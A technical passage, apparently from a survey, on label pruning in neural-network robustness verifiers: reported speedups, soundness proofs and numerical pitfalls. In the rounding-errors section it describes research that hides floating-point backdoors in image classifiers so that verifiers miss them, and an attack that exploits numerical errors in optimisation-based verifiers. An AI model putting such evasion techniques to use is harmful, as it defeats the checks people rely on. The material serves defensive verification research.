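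Experiments confirm that neuron stability affects verification speed, but they do not separate its effect from that of ruling out labels. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, first made networks easier to verify by training them to have many zero weights. Also training for stable ReLUs made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Some of that gain could have come from ruling out more labels, since having more stable ReLUs tends to narrow the output intervals.

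The same problem affects an experiment in which Tjeng and colleagues switched off parts of their verifier one at a time. When they computed bounds over all valid images instead of the perturbation region, the time for the main problem rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds. The much looser bounds would have left both more ReLUs unstable and more labels in the query. They also switched off two other features, but not label elimination. To measure its effect, they would have had to run the same verifier on the same images, with identical bounds on the hidden neurons, with and without label elimination.

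## How much verification time is saved

Screening out labels before verification cut the total time for 100 images by more than 99% in one experiment and increased it by almost a quarter in another. Most of the evidence comes from Wan et al. and Guo et al., who ran a fast screening program before existing verifiers. The largest savings came from images for which the screening ruled out every target label, so the slow verifier never had to run. Ruling out only some of an image's labels seems to save much less.

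### When pruning pays

For one image, let B be the time needed to bound the hidden neurons, P the extra time needed to test the labels, and s_j the solver's time for target label j. If the solver checks the labels separately and reuses the same bounds for each, the total times are

without pruning: B + the sum of s_j over all K − 1 targets,

with pruning: B + P + the sum of s_j over the remaining targets.

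Pruning therefore saves time exactly when P is less than the solver time of the labels it removes. The bounding time B does not affect whether pruning pays, but it limits the speedup. If pruning removes r labels and every label takes s seconds, the verifier becomes faster by a factor of

(B + (K − 1)s) / (B + P + (K − 1 − r)s).

Suppose nine target labels take 10 seconds each to verify, and a one-second test rules out six of them. If bounding takes another 10 seconds, the test cuts the total from 100 seconds to 41. If bounding takes 1,000 seconds, the test still saves 59 seconds, but the total falls only from 1,090 seconds to 1,031.

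The formula probably overestimates the savings, because the labels a quick test can remove are likely to be those the solver would have ruled out fastest. If the six removed labels take 1 second each and the other three take 28 seconds each, the solver time without pruning is still 90 seconds, but pruning saves only 5 seconds. On a non-robust image, the solver can stop at the first adversarial example, so removing labels it would not have reached saves no time.

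Wan's and Guo's teams used a different arrangement. Their screening computes its own bounds with symbolic intervals before the back-end verifier starts. If it removes every label, the back-end verifier does not run at all, which saves B as well. Suppose the back-end verifier takes D seconds per image regardless of how many labels remain, and the screening removes every label on a share q of the images. The mean time then changes from D to

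P + (1 − q)D,

so the screening pays when q is greater than P/D.

### Results with MIPVerify, DeepZ and Neurify

Wan and colleagues tested three verifiers on 100 images of handwritten digits, using three fully connected networks trained without adversarial training. They stopped any run after three hours. The table gives total times for MIPVerify, the complete verifier. The second number in each sum is the screening time.

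| Hidden layers | ε | MIPVerify alone | With screening | Speedup | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 | 1 | 84.20 s | 2.18 + 0.15 s | 36.1 | 96 of 99 |
| 2 × 24 | 3 | 275.48 s | 70.82 + 0.20 s | 3.9 | 93 of 99 |
| 2 × 24 | 5 | 526.75 s | 348.12 + 0.37 s | 1.5 | 85 of 99 |
| 2 × 24 | 7 | 764.89 s | 692.29 + 0.44 s | 1.1 | 53 of 99 |
| 2 × 24 | 11 | 1,217.51 s | 1,210.78 + 0.51 s | 1.01 | 19 of 99 |
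| 2 × 100 | 1 | 1,033.85 s | 60.65 + 0.92 s | 16.8 | 98 of 98 |
| 2 × 100 | 3 | 3,400.88 s | 1,222.44 + 1.18 s | 2.8 | 96 of 98 |
| 2 × 100 | 5 | 8,301.88 s | 7,635.60 + 1.36 s | 1.1 | 93 of 98 |
| 5 × 100 | 1 | 3,802.77 s | 2,741.02 + 2.37 s | 1.4 | 99 of 99 |

Neither paper states the unit of ε, but it is almost certainly one grey level out of 255. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, ε = 1 would let any image turn into any other, and no useful classifier could be robust. In grey levels, ε = 1 equals about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale, and ε = 11 equals about 0.043.

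The speedup is greatest at ε = 1, but the screening saves the most seconds at ε = 3. On the smallest network, it saves 82 seconds at ε = 1 and 204 at ε = 3. On the 2 × 100 network, it saves 972 seconds at ε = 1 and 2,177 at ε = 3. Queries take longer on a larger region, so avoiding each one saves more time. The total saving therefore grows with the region until the screening can no longer rule out enough labels.

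Screening reduced verification time by only 8% on the 2 × 100 network at ε = 5, although MIPVerify proved 93 of the 98 images robust. A perfect screening would have removed all nine labels for each of those 93 images. Unless the other five images took up nearly all the time, the saving must have been small because the screening's intervals were too loose, not because of real adversarial examples.

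At ε = 11, the total saving on the smallest network was about 6 seconds out of 1,218, even though 80 of the 99 images have an adversarial example and checking the most vulnerable label first should help on such images. One possible reason is that MIPVerify alone could already stop at the first adversarial example it found, whichever label it belonged to.

DeepZ, an incomplete verifier, is so fast on small networks that the screening time matters. On the 2 × 24 network, screening cut the total time from 4.01 to 0.64 seconds at ε = 1 but raised it from 4.14 to 4.74 seconds at ε = 7, an increase of about 14.5%. Screening took 0.44 seconds, or 11% of DeepZ's time, so it would have had to settle about 11% of the images to make up for the time it added. For MIPVerify, the same 0.44 seconds is only 0.06% of the total, and settling a single image of average difficulty would save more time than that.

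The modified version of DeepZ took 0.60 seconds longer, but the exact size of the slowdown is uncertain. DeepZ alone took 4.14, 4.82 and 4.11 seconds at ε = 7, 9 and 11, which is a wider variation than the added time.

Guo and colleagues credit ordering alone for their speedup with the third verifier, Neurify, because it already discards impossible labels. Wan and colleagues' earlier results also count against this explanation. At ε = 1, every correctly classified image is robust on both the 2 × 100 and the 5 × 100 network, so a better order can't find an adversarial example sooner. Yet the time spent in Neurify fell from 3.09 to 1.05 seconds on the first network and from 5.42 to 2.73 seconds on the second, probably because the screening had settled many of the images before Neurify started. A small part of the difference arose because Neurify, when run alone, also processed one or two misclassified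 images that the modified version skipped. With the screening time included, the savings were 36% and 6%.

Neurify became slower in nine of the 18 combinations of network and ε, by up to 24%. It also proved more images robust in some cases. On the 2 × 24 network at ε = 7, the number rose from 44 to 49 while total time fell by 12%. Neurify gives up after a set number of refinement steps, and Wan's team think a better order makes it less likely to reach that limit. Separate queries may also help because they give each label its own limit.

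### What the 219-fold speedup measures

Guo and colleagues extended the experiment to eight networks, five of them convolutional, and added a fourth verifier, DeepPoly. Their times are not comparable with those in the earlier paper. For the same 2 × 24 network at ε = 1, DeepZ alone took 19.22 seconds in their experiment and 4.01 seconds in the earlier one, although both teams list the same processor model.

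The paper defines acceleration as the time saved divided by the new time, which is one less than the usual speedup. An acceleration of 0.15 means the tool became 1.15 times as fast. The table gives the usual speedup, recomputed from the paper's DeepZ times.

| Network | ε | DeepZ alone | Screening | DeepZ after screening | Speedup | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNN1 (2 × 24) | 1 | 19.22 s | 0.05 s | 1.38 s | 13.4 | 96 of 99 |
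| FNN1 (2 × 24) | 7 | 19.57 s | 0.05 s | 19.16 s | 1.02 | 24 of 99 |
| FNN3 (5 × 100) | 1 | 179.57 s | 0.54 s | 156.28 s | 1.15 | 99 of 99 |
| CNN1 | 1 | 136.49 s | 4.82 s | 0.23 s | 27.0 | 100 of 100 |
| CNN1 | 15 | 176.46 s | 4.84 s | 85.63 s | 1.95 | 89 of 100 |
| CNN2 | 5 | 2,362.05 s | 10.54 s | 0.22 s | 219.5 | 100 of 100 |
| CNN3 | 1 | 1,225.32 s | 104.37 s | 0.22 s | 11.7 | 95 of 95 |
| CNN3 | 35 | 2,901.56 s | 106.82 s | 290.05 s | 7.3 | 86 of 95 |

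The largest speedup, 219.5×, was on CNN2 at ε = 5, where screening evidently removed every label on all 100 images. Screening took 98% of the new method's running time, and the remaining 0.22 seconds is about a hundredth of what DeepZ normally needs for one image. The speedup therefore compares the speeds of two incomplete verifiers, symbolic intervals and DeepZ, on images that both can prove robust.

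The speedup is a poor measure of how many labels the screening removed. At ε = 1, the screening apparently removed every label on CNN1, CNN2 and CNN3, but the speedups were 27×, 199× and 12×. CNN3 has the smallest speedup because its 48,064 ReLUs make the screening slow, at about 1.1 seconds per image.

The share of DeepZ's original time that remains after screening is a better guide, but it seems to depend on how many images have labels left rather than how many labels are left. On CNN1, the modified tool spent 0.23 seconds outside the screening even when no image needed DeepZ. Subtracting this from its times at larger ε and dividing by DeepZ's average time per image gives 0.98 at ε = 3, 2.95 at ε = 5, 5.03 at both ε = 7 and ε = 9, and 14.1 at ε = 11. These are close to whole numbers, which suggests that DeepZ took as long as usual on any image with a label left, however many labels were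 left. This is expected because DeepZ works forwards from the input and bounds all the outputs in a single pass.

If so, DeepZ took a fixed time D per image, like the back-end verifier in the second model above. Removing labels therefore saved no DeepZ time unless all nine of an image's labels were removed, which saved the full D.

The same calculation for FNN3 at ε = 1 suggests that about 86 of the 99 images still had at least one label after screening. DeepZ then proved all 99 images robust, so the network could not have output any of those labels within the allowed perturbation. Out of 891 labels, between 86 (one per image) and 774 (nine per image) could have remained. The speedup of 1.15 shows that screening rarely ruled out every label for an image on this network, but not how many labels it ruled out in total.

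For CNN2, the printed accelerations in five of the rows after ε = 5 do not match the printed times. The earlier CNN2 rows match, and the rows for the other networks match apart from small rounding differences.

| ε on CNN2 | Speedup from the printed times | Speedup from the printed acceleration | Images left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 0 of 100 |
| 9 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 2 of 100 |
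| 11 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 5 of 100 |
| 15 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 18 of 100 |
| 25 | 2.4 | 1.02 | 92 of 100 |

The error is probably in the printed times rather than the printed accelerations. At ε = 25, DeepZ left 92 images undecided both with and without screening. The modified tool must therefore have run DeepZ on at least 92 images, yet its printed time is only 42% of the original tool's. The printed acceleration implies that DeepZ ran on about 98 images, which is plausible. The speedups recomputed from the times are therefore probably too high in these five rows.

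Guo and colleagues report that the largest speedup with MIPVerify was 36.63, again for FNN1 at ε = 1. DeepPoly's gains were small on the fully connected networks, where it was already fast, and similar to DeepZ's on the convolutional networks.

### What the original tools already did

A speedup depends on the baseline tool. Wan and colleagues attribute theirs to MIPVerify treating all wrong labels alike and searching for an adversarial example for all of them. But Tjeng and colleagues, who developed MIPVerify, describe label elimination as one of the two reasons it can handle large networks.

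The timing of label removal in each tool helps reconcile the two accounts. MIPVerify compares the outputs only after it has bounded the hidden neurons, often by solving a linear program for each bound, so it has already used the time B by then. The added screening uses faster bounds and can finish an image before MIPVerify starts. It therefore saves time for anyone who uses MIPVerify as it is, but these savings are not evidence that MIPVerify lacked label pruning.

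Tjeng and colleagues switched off parts of their verifier one at a time and timed it on the small convolutional digit network with certified training at ε = 0.1 (on the 0-to-1 scale). The table gives these times, and its last column gives the greatest possible speedup from removing all remaining work on the main problem.

| Version of the verifier | Bounding | Main problem | Greatest possible speedup |
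|---|---|---|---|
| All features on | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.02 |
| Linear programming without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.01 |
| Bounds over all valid images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 38.9 |
| One symmetric bound for each ReLU | 4,465.11 s | 133.03 s | 1.03 |

With all features on, MIPVerify takes 3.52 seconds per image. Screening the labels first could save nearly all of that time if it ruled out every label. If even one label remained, MIPVerify would still need to compute its bounds on the hidden neurons, and screening would save at most 0.08 seconds.

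In the third row, pruning after bounding could save a lot of time, because solving the main problem takes up 97% of the time. (The bounding time in that row excludes a one-time calculation for all images, which takes 3,593 seconds.) The time pruning can save therefore depends on the verifier's other features, even when the network and images are the same.

The network in this experiment was also unusually easy to verify. The solver needed an average of fewer than two linear programs per image for the main problem, compared with 750 on an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The main problem probably takes a much larger share of the time on the second network, so pruning after bounding could save more there.

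The choice of solver can affect verification time more than many of the reported speedups do. On the network with certified training, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier took 3.52 seconds per image with the commercial solver Gurobi, 18.92 with Cbc and 35.78 with GLPK, both open-source.

Neither Wan's nor Guo's team tested a version that skips an image when the screening removes all its labels but otherwise passes every label to the verifier. Comparing that version's running time with theirs would show how much time partial pruning saves. The whole-number pattern suggests that it saves almost none with DeepZ, but the published totals are not enough to tell for MIPVerify.

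### What carries over to current GPU verifiers

Current verifiers already include the step that produced most of these savings. α,β-CROWN usually tries fast incomplete bounds on the whole problem before it starts branch and bound, so an image that those bounds can settle never reaches the slow stage. Adding a similar screening step before α,β-CROWN would mostly repeat work. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, consisted only of an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, with no branch and bound. It placed ninth out of 13 tools.

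These verifiers also have less to gain from checking the most vulnerable label first. By default, α,β-CROWN searches for adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, before it tries a proof. MathWorks lists 100 steps and 64 random restarts as the defaults. If the attack succeeds, the verifier needs no proof for any label. Tjeng and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often the attack succeeds. Among correctly classified images that had an adversarial example, PGD found one for about 89% on their small network trained for ε = 0.1 and 57% on the one trained for ε = 0.4. A good order could still help when an adversarial example exists but the attack misses it.

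Partial pruning is more likely to save time on a GPU in one respect. The first CROWN pass already computes the margins, so P is close to zero and dropping the proved labels can hardly slow the verifier down. But the saving may be small, because the GPU handles many labels in parallel and the α-CROWN optimisation may stop before its maximum of 100 rounds. The MathWorks default is to stop after 10 rounds without improvement.

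The old ratios do not apply to GPUs, which compute each bound much faster. Zhou and colleagues compared their GPU method for tightening bounds with Gurobi inside the same branch-and-bound verifier. The bounds were about equally accurate, but a round took 0.0028 seconds on the GPU and 2.47 seconds with Gurobi, even with Gurobi limited to ten iterations. A label that took minutes to check with a 2020 solver may now take a fraction of a second, so removing it saves correspondingly less time.

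Competition results indicate roughly how much time screening could save. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an earlier version of the verifier, β-CROWN, proved 119 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances in an average of 8.15 seconds each and 135 of 200 Tiny ImageNet instances in an average of 8.65 seconds. Both benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can verify, so any saving from CROWN-based screening would have to come from partial pruning. On the proved instances, it could save at most part of those 8 or 9 seconds. It might save more on instances that run until the time limit, and might allow the verifier to settle some of them.

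No ablation from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the effect of label pruning in a GPU verifier. Zhou and colleagues tested clipping, which shrinks the region to be searched. With clipping, β-CROWN's average time on CIFAR-100 fell to 6.59 seconds and the number of proved instances rose to 126, but these results do not separate the effect of dropping labels. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* also does not report how much time its verifier saves by dropping proved labels.

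The competition does not measure the effect separately either, because it scores whole tools. ACT, which placed tenth in 2026, draws on eager falsification, but its search also uses several other techniques. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) orders the subproblems of branch and bound instead of labels. Its worked example uses a network with a single output, so there are no labels to prune.

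Pruning is still clearly worthwhile for verifiers that solve a slow problem for every label. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) gives times for one input of class 8 and a single target, class 0, at ε = 0.2. One version of the verifier took 37.03 minutes to prove robustness against this target, and a faster version took 17.70 minutes. Even with the faster version, running a one-second test on each label would save time overall if it removed one such label in a thousand.

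## Which guarantees survive, and when pruning is unsafe

If the certified bounds are valid, pruning cannot make a verifier report a non-robust case as robust, and a complete verifier stays complete. But rounding errors can make the bounds invalid. Rule B also gives wrong answers to some questions about a classifier other than robustness, and Rule A gives wrong answers to a few of them.

### Soundness and completeness

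Let S be the set of target labels left after pruning. Rule A and the margin bound drop a target by comparing it with the original label y, and Rule B drops one by comparing it with another target. If a tie with y counts as a failure, both guarantees rest on one fact:

**At every adversarial example z, some label in S scores at least as high as y.**

To prove it, take a target j with f_j(z) ≥ f_y(z).

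1. If j is in S, there is nothing left to prove.
2. Otherwise Rule B must have dropped j, because Rule A and the margin bound only drop labels that stay below y throughout the region.
3. Rule B dropped j because of another target k with f_k(z) ≥ f_j(z). So f_k(z) ≥ f_y(z), and the same argument applies to k.
4. Each step leads to a new label, since Rule B may not drop labels in a circle. There are finitely many labels, so the chain ends at one in S.

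Soundness follows directly. If a sound back-end verifier proves that every label in S stays below y, no adversarial example can exist.

Pruning preserves completeness if the back-end verifier can settle every label in S. If the network is robust, the verifier proves that the score of each label in S stays below that of y throughout the region. If the network is not robust, the score of some label in S reaches that of y at some input in the region, and the verifier finds such an input. That input is also an adversarial example for the original problem, because pruning doesn't change the network or the region.

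The proof allows the tests to run in any order. Suppose Rule B drops label j because of label k, and a margin bound later rules out k. Output j never exceeds output k, and output k stays below output y, so output j also stays below output y. The verifier therefore needs to keep k on the list only until it has ruled k out against y.

Wan and colleagues write that their algorithm is complete if and only if the back-end verifier is. The "only if" is too strong, because the back-end verifier needs to be complete only on the labels it receives. Guo and colleagues claim just the "if" part, on the grounds that their method affects only the order of the labels. But the method also drops labels, and for those the guarantee depends on valid bounds.

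The bounding step can safely be incomplete, because a failed comparison only leaves a label on the list. In the extreme case, where every output has the bounds −∞ and ∞, the verifier drops no labels and the back-end verifier does the same work as it would without pruning.

The experiments are consistent with the proof. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, MIPVerify proved the same number of images robust with and without screening in all ten combinations of network and ε that it finished, and so did DeepZ in all 18 combinations. Screening can only add to the images that DeepZ proves robust, so DeepZ's equal totals also mean that screening never proved an image robust that DeepZ alone could not.

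### Verdicts under time and refinement limits

If one sound verifier proves robustness, another cannot find a real adversarial example for the same query. But when a verifier runs under a limit, pruning can change "unknown" to a definite verdict or the reverse.

For example, Neurify proved 44 images robust on the 2 × 24 network at ε = 7, and the modified version proved 49. MIPVerify, which is complete, proved 53, so the modification closed about half the gap. Across all 18 combinations of network and ε, the number of images proved robust rose in nine and fell in two. Both decreases are counting artefacts, because Neurify counts a misclassified image as robust if its wrong label is stable, whereas the modified tool excludes such images.

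The order of the labels does not change the total work on a robust image, although Wan and colleagues attribute their result to it. Suppose three labels need 30, 40 and 50 steps and share a limit of 100. They need 120 steps in total, so no order succeeds. Dropping the first label reduces the total to 90, which fits. Giving each label its own limit of 100 would also work. The experiment does not separate the effect of dropping labels from the effect of giving each label its own limit.

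Pruning can also make a solver time out on a problem it would otherwise have decided. If the solver needs 99 of its 100 seconds, a two-second screening that removes no labels puts it over the limit. Rule B may also drop a label for which a heuristic search would have quickly found an adversarial example. The same example works against the label that remains, but a search aimed at that label may take a different path and run out of time.

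A changed verdict can affect later queries too. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses a verifier to find which input features matter to a prediction. The method tests the features in turn, and each result determines which features may vary in the next query. In an example with nine features, the eighth was harmless when earlier features whose queries had timed out were held fixed, but changed the prediction when those features could vary. The method therefore records timeouts separately as "unknown". A tool that lists vulnerable labels should do the same, since a label not ruled out by the time limit may still be harmless.

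### Reusing work from one label to the next

Separate queries can repeat work. Wan and colleagues suspected this was why their DeepZ times did not always follow a steady trend as ε grew, and they left the reuse of intermediate results to future work. Current verifiers already share the initial bounds on the hidden neurons across queries, but sharing results from the later search is harder.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a method for verifying a series of related queries. As the verifier splits a query into cases, it records conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU phases that it has ruled out. A SAT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied, then uses these conflicts to discard cases in later queries. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. Reusing conflicts is sound when the new query refines the old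 one, which roughly means that any counterexample to the new query would also be a counterexample to the old one.

Queries for two different target labels do not usually meet this condition. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the original label's output is always 0, and two targets have the outputs

f_1 = ReLU(x) − 2 and f_2 = ReLU(−x) − 0.5.

While checking label 1, the verifier may record that no counterexample exists when ReLU(x) is inactive, since f_1 is then −2. If it reused this conflict for label 2, it would discard every x below 0 and miss every adversarial example, because label 2 reaches the original label's output exactly when x ≤ −0.5.

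Some conflicts carry over from one target label to another. For example, no input can make ReLU(x) inactive and ReLU(x − 1) active, whatever the target label, because x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1. A conflict from a joint query also holds for each label in that query, because it rules out adversarial examples for all of them.

A verifier can always safely reuse the splits from an earlier query if it discards the conclusions. The active and inactive cases of a ReLU together cover the whole region for any target label, so the verifier can start the next query from the old cases if it computes new margin bounds for each. De Palma and colleagues reuse branches from earlier queries, although their queries differ in which inputs may change, not in the target label. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shares work between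 images for which the network computes similar values.

### Rounding errors

The proofs assume that every output lies between its computed bounds. Rounding errors can make a bound slightly too tight, and pruning may then drop a label that can score higher than the original one. The back-end verifier never receives that label, so it cannot correct the mistake and may wrongly declare the network robust. A verdict that the network is not robust is easier to check, because anyone can run the network on the reported adversarial example.

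Guo and colleagues compute their symbolic intervals with BLAS, a standard library for matrix arithmetic. Such libraries normally round to the nearest representable number, so the bounds may be slightly too tight unless the program widens them afterwards. One precaution is to drop label j only if

u_j + t < l_y,

where t is larger than the combined rounding error in the two bounds. A larger t keeps more labels on the list, which takes more time but does not affect soundness.

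Outward rounding, which Neurify uses, also gives valid bounds, but only for a network computed in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that such bounds can be wrong for the deployed network. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware, software library and number of images processed at once.

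A shortened version of one of their sums shows how this could affect Rule A. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Suppose the original label's output is

1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴

and a target's output is always 1. Added from left to right, the sum is exactly 2. Interval arithmetic in the same order gives [2, 2], even with outward rounding, so Rule A drops the target. But if the deployed network starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones, each 1 disappears in rounding and the output is 0. The network then predicts the target that the verifier dropped.

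Szász and colleagues built sums like this into a digit classifier so that a change in the result would switch on a backdoor. On a GPU, one of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. The researchers tested ten verifier configurations, including versions of MIPVerify, DeepZ, DeepPoly and β-CROWN. All ten detected the backdoor in the easiest sum but missed one that depended on numerical precision and another hidden in the hardest sum. None of the deployment settings they tried triggered the backdoor in the hardest sum.

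They designed these networks to deceive verifiers, so the results do not measure how often rounding changes a verdict on an ordinary network. They also did not test label pruning separately. Still, every tool they tested was unsound for some deployed network, and adding a pruning step based on the same kind of bounds would not fix that.

A further risk is that numerical errors make an optimisation solver's bounds wrong. Szász and colleagues also ran an older attack by Zombori and colleagues, which exploits such errors in the verifier. The attack succeeded against MIPVerify and two other tools that use optimisation, but against none of the tools that relied on bound propagation. Dropping a label because of a linear program's result may therefore be less safe than dropping it because of outward-rounded intervals.

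Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment to be sound for deployed networks. If the environment is deterministic, for instance, a verifier can compute its bounds with the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed network.

A verifier could also save the bounds behind each dropped label so that a second program can check them. LeanDojo's *CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta* documents a checker that recomputes such bounds in Lean, a proof assistant, and accepts them if they agree within a small tolerance. If the gap that ruled out a label is no larger than this tolerance, the label needs a closer check. Another quick test is to run an attack against the dropped labels. If the attack succeeds, the bounds were wrong, but they may still be wrong if it fails.

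### Questions for which pruning is unsafe

The proofs above cover only whether the network keeps its original label. Other questions, even similar ones, need their own proofs. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) found in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that naively reducing a multiclass problem to one-versus-other problems can give incorrect results for tree ensembles, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees.

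The table shows which questions a verifier can still answer correctly if it simply ignores the labels it has dropped.

| Question | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the network robust? | safe | safe |
| Which labels can the network predict? | safe | safe if u_j < l_k |
| Which labels can overtake the original one? | safe | unsafe |
| Does the original label stay among the k highest? | safe | unsafe |
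| Do the same k labels stay highest? | unsafe | unsafe |
| What is the original label's smallest lead? | unsafe | safe |
| Does the network's confidence stay high? | unsafe | unsafe |
| Which outputs can exceed a fixed threshold? | unsafe | unsafe |

**Overtaking.** A network with one input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show where Rule B fails. Let its outputs be

f_1 = 6 − 4x, f_2 = 5, f_3 = 3 + x.

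At x = 0, the scores of labels 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 5 and 3, so label 1 is the original. At x = 1, they are 2, 5 and 4, so labels 2 and 3 both overtake it. Rule B drops label 3 because its upper bound of 4 is below label 2's lower bound of 5. A list of the labels that can overtake the original would then wrongly omit label 3 and contain only label 2. Rule A keeps label 3 because its upper bound of 4 is above label 1's lower bound of 2. In general, Rule A never removes a label that can overtake the original.

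**Top-k predictions.** Some applications accept a prediction if the right label is among the k highest-scoring labels. In the same network, label 1 falls to third place at x = 1. But once Rule B drops label 3, label 2 is the only remaining label that can overtake label 1, so a verifier would wrongly conclude that label 1 always stays in the top two. Rule A is safe because the labels it drops never rank above the original label.

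A stricter version of Rule B also works for this question. A verifier may drop label j if at least k of the remaining targets have lower bounds of at least u_j. Whenever label j overtakes the original label, those k targets do too, so the original label is outside the top k even without counting j. With k = 1, this is the ordinary Rule B.

*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) uses a different definition, under which the set of the k highest-scoring labels must stay the same. In its example, a perturbation makes the network classify a handwritten 7 as a 9. The two highest-scoring labels are 7 and 9 both before and after, so the image passes the top-2 test although the network is not robust in the ordinary sense.

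Rule A is unsafe under this definition. Suppose the outputs are 10, 5 and 4 + 2x, again with x between −1 and 1. The upper bounds of labels 2 and 3 are 5 and 6, so Rule A drops both, and label 1 does always score highest. But at x = 1 label 3 scores 6 and replaces label 2 in the top two. A verifier has to compare every label in the original top k with every label outside it, which for k = 2 and ten labels is 2 · 8 = 16 comparisons. Rule B can safely shorten this list if both labels it compares are outside the original top k, because the higher-scoring label would enter the set whenever the lower-scoring one did.

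Rule B preserves the original label's smallest lead, because the lead over a dropped label is never smaller than the lead over the label that replaced it. Rule A may not preserve it. Suppose label 1 is the original label and labels 1, 2 and 3 have outputs s + 5, s and 4, with s between 0 and 10. Rule A drops label 3 because its output of 4 is below label 1's minimum of 5. The smallest remaining lead is 5, but the lead over label 3 is only 1 when s = 0. De Palma and colleagues use a lower bound on the smallest lead to decide the order in which they test input features, so dropping labels by Rule A could change that order.

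Confidence, the percentage that the softmax function assigns to a label, depends on all the outputs. Suppose the original label scores 2 and nine targets score 0. The confidence is then 100 · e²/(e² + 9), or about 45%. If a verifier drops eight of the targets and leaves them out of the sum, it gets 88%. For a network with m labels, Afzal and colleagues guarantee a confidence above b percent if the label's lead over its strongest competitor is greater than

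ln((m − 1) · b/(100 − b)).

For b = 80, this is 3.58 with ten labels but 1.39 with two, so a verifier that prunes eight labels must still use m = 10. Changes in confidence can matter even when the predicted label is stable. In one example, a perturbation reduced a network's confidence that an image showed a ship from 96.17% to 22.21%, but the network still predicted "ship".

**Several labels at once.** A multi-label classifier can assign more than one label to an input, such as both "person" and "bicycle" to an image. Suppose it assigns every label whose output is above 0, and the outputs for labels 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 2 and x − 0.5, with x between −1 and 1. Labels 1 and 2 are always assigned, but label 3 is assigned only when x is above 0.5. Label 3's upper bound is 0.5, so Rule A drops it by comparison with label 1, and Rule B drops it by comparison with label 2, even though it is the only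 label whose status can change. The test should instead compare each output's interval with the threshold, which settles labels 1 and 2 and leaves label 3 to the solver.

Other multi-label classifiers report a fixed number of the highest-scoring labels, so the top-k questions apply to them too. The guarantee can also be a count, as in *MultiGuard* (2022), which describes a defence that certifies how many of an input's correct labels the classifier will still report after a perturbation of limited size.

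*Robustness Verification of Multi-label Neural Network Classifiers* (Mour and Drachsler-Cohen, 2024) introduces MuLLoC, a sound and complete verifier that determines which labels are robust in a given region. An attack on a multi-label classifier can add a label to the output or remove one, so MuLLoC has to give a separate answer for each label. It starts with quick queries, including sampling inputs and analysing how pairs of labels relate, then settles the remaining labels with an exact mixed-integer program designed for multi-label classifiers.

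On convolutional networks for three image datasets, the quick queries settled 96.84% of the labels, and the whole analysis took 23.22 minutes on average. This percentage cannot be compared with the elimination rates for Rules A and B, because it also counts labels that the quick queries showed to be non-robust.
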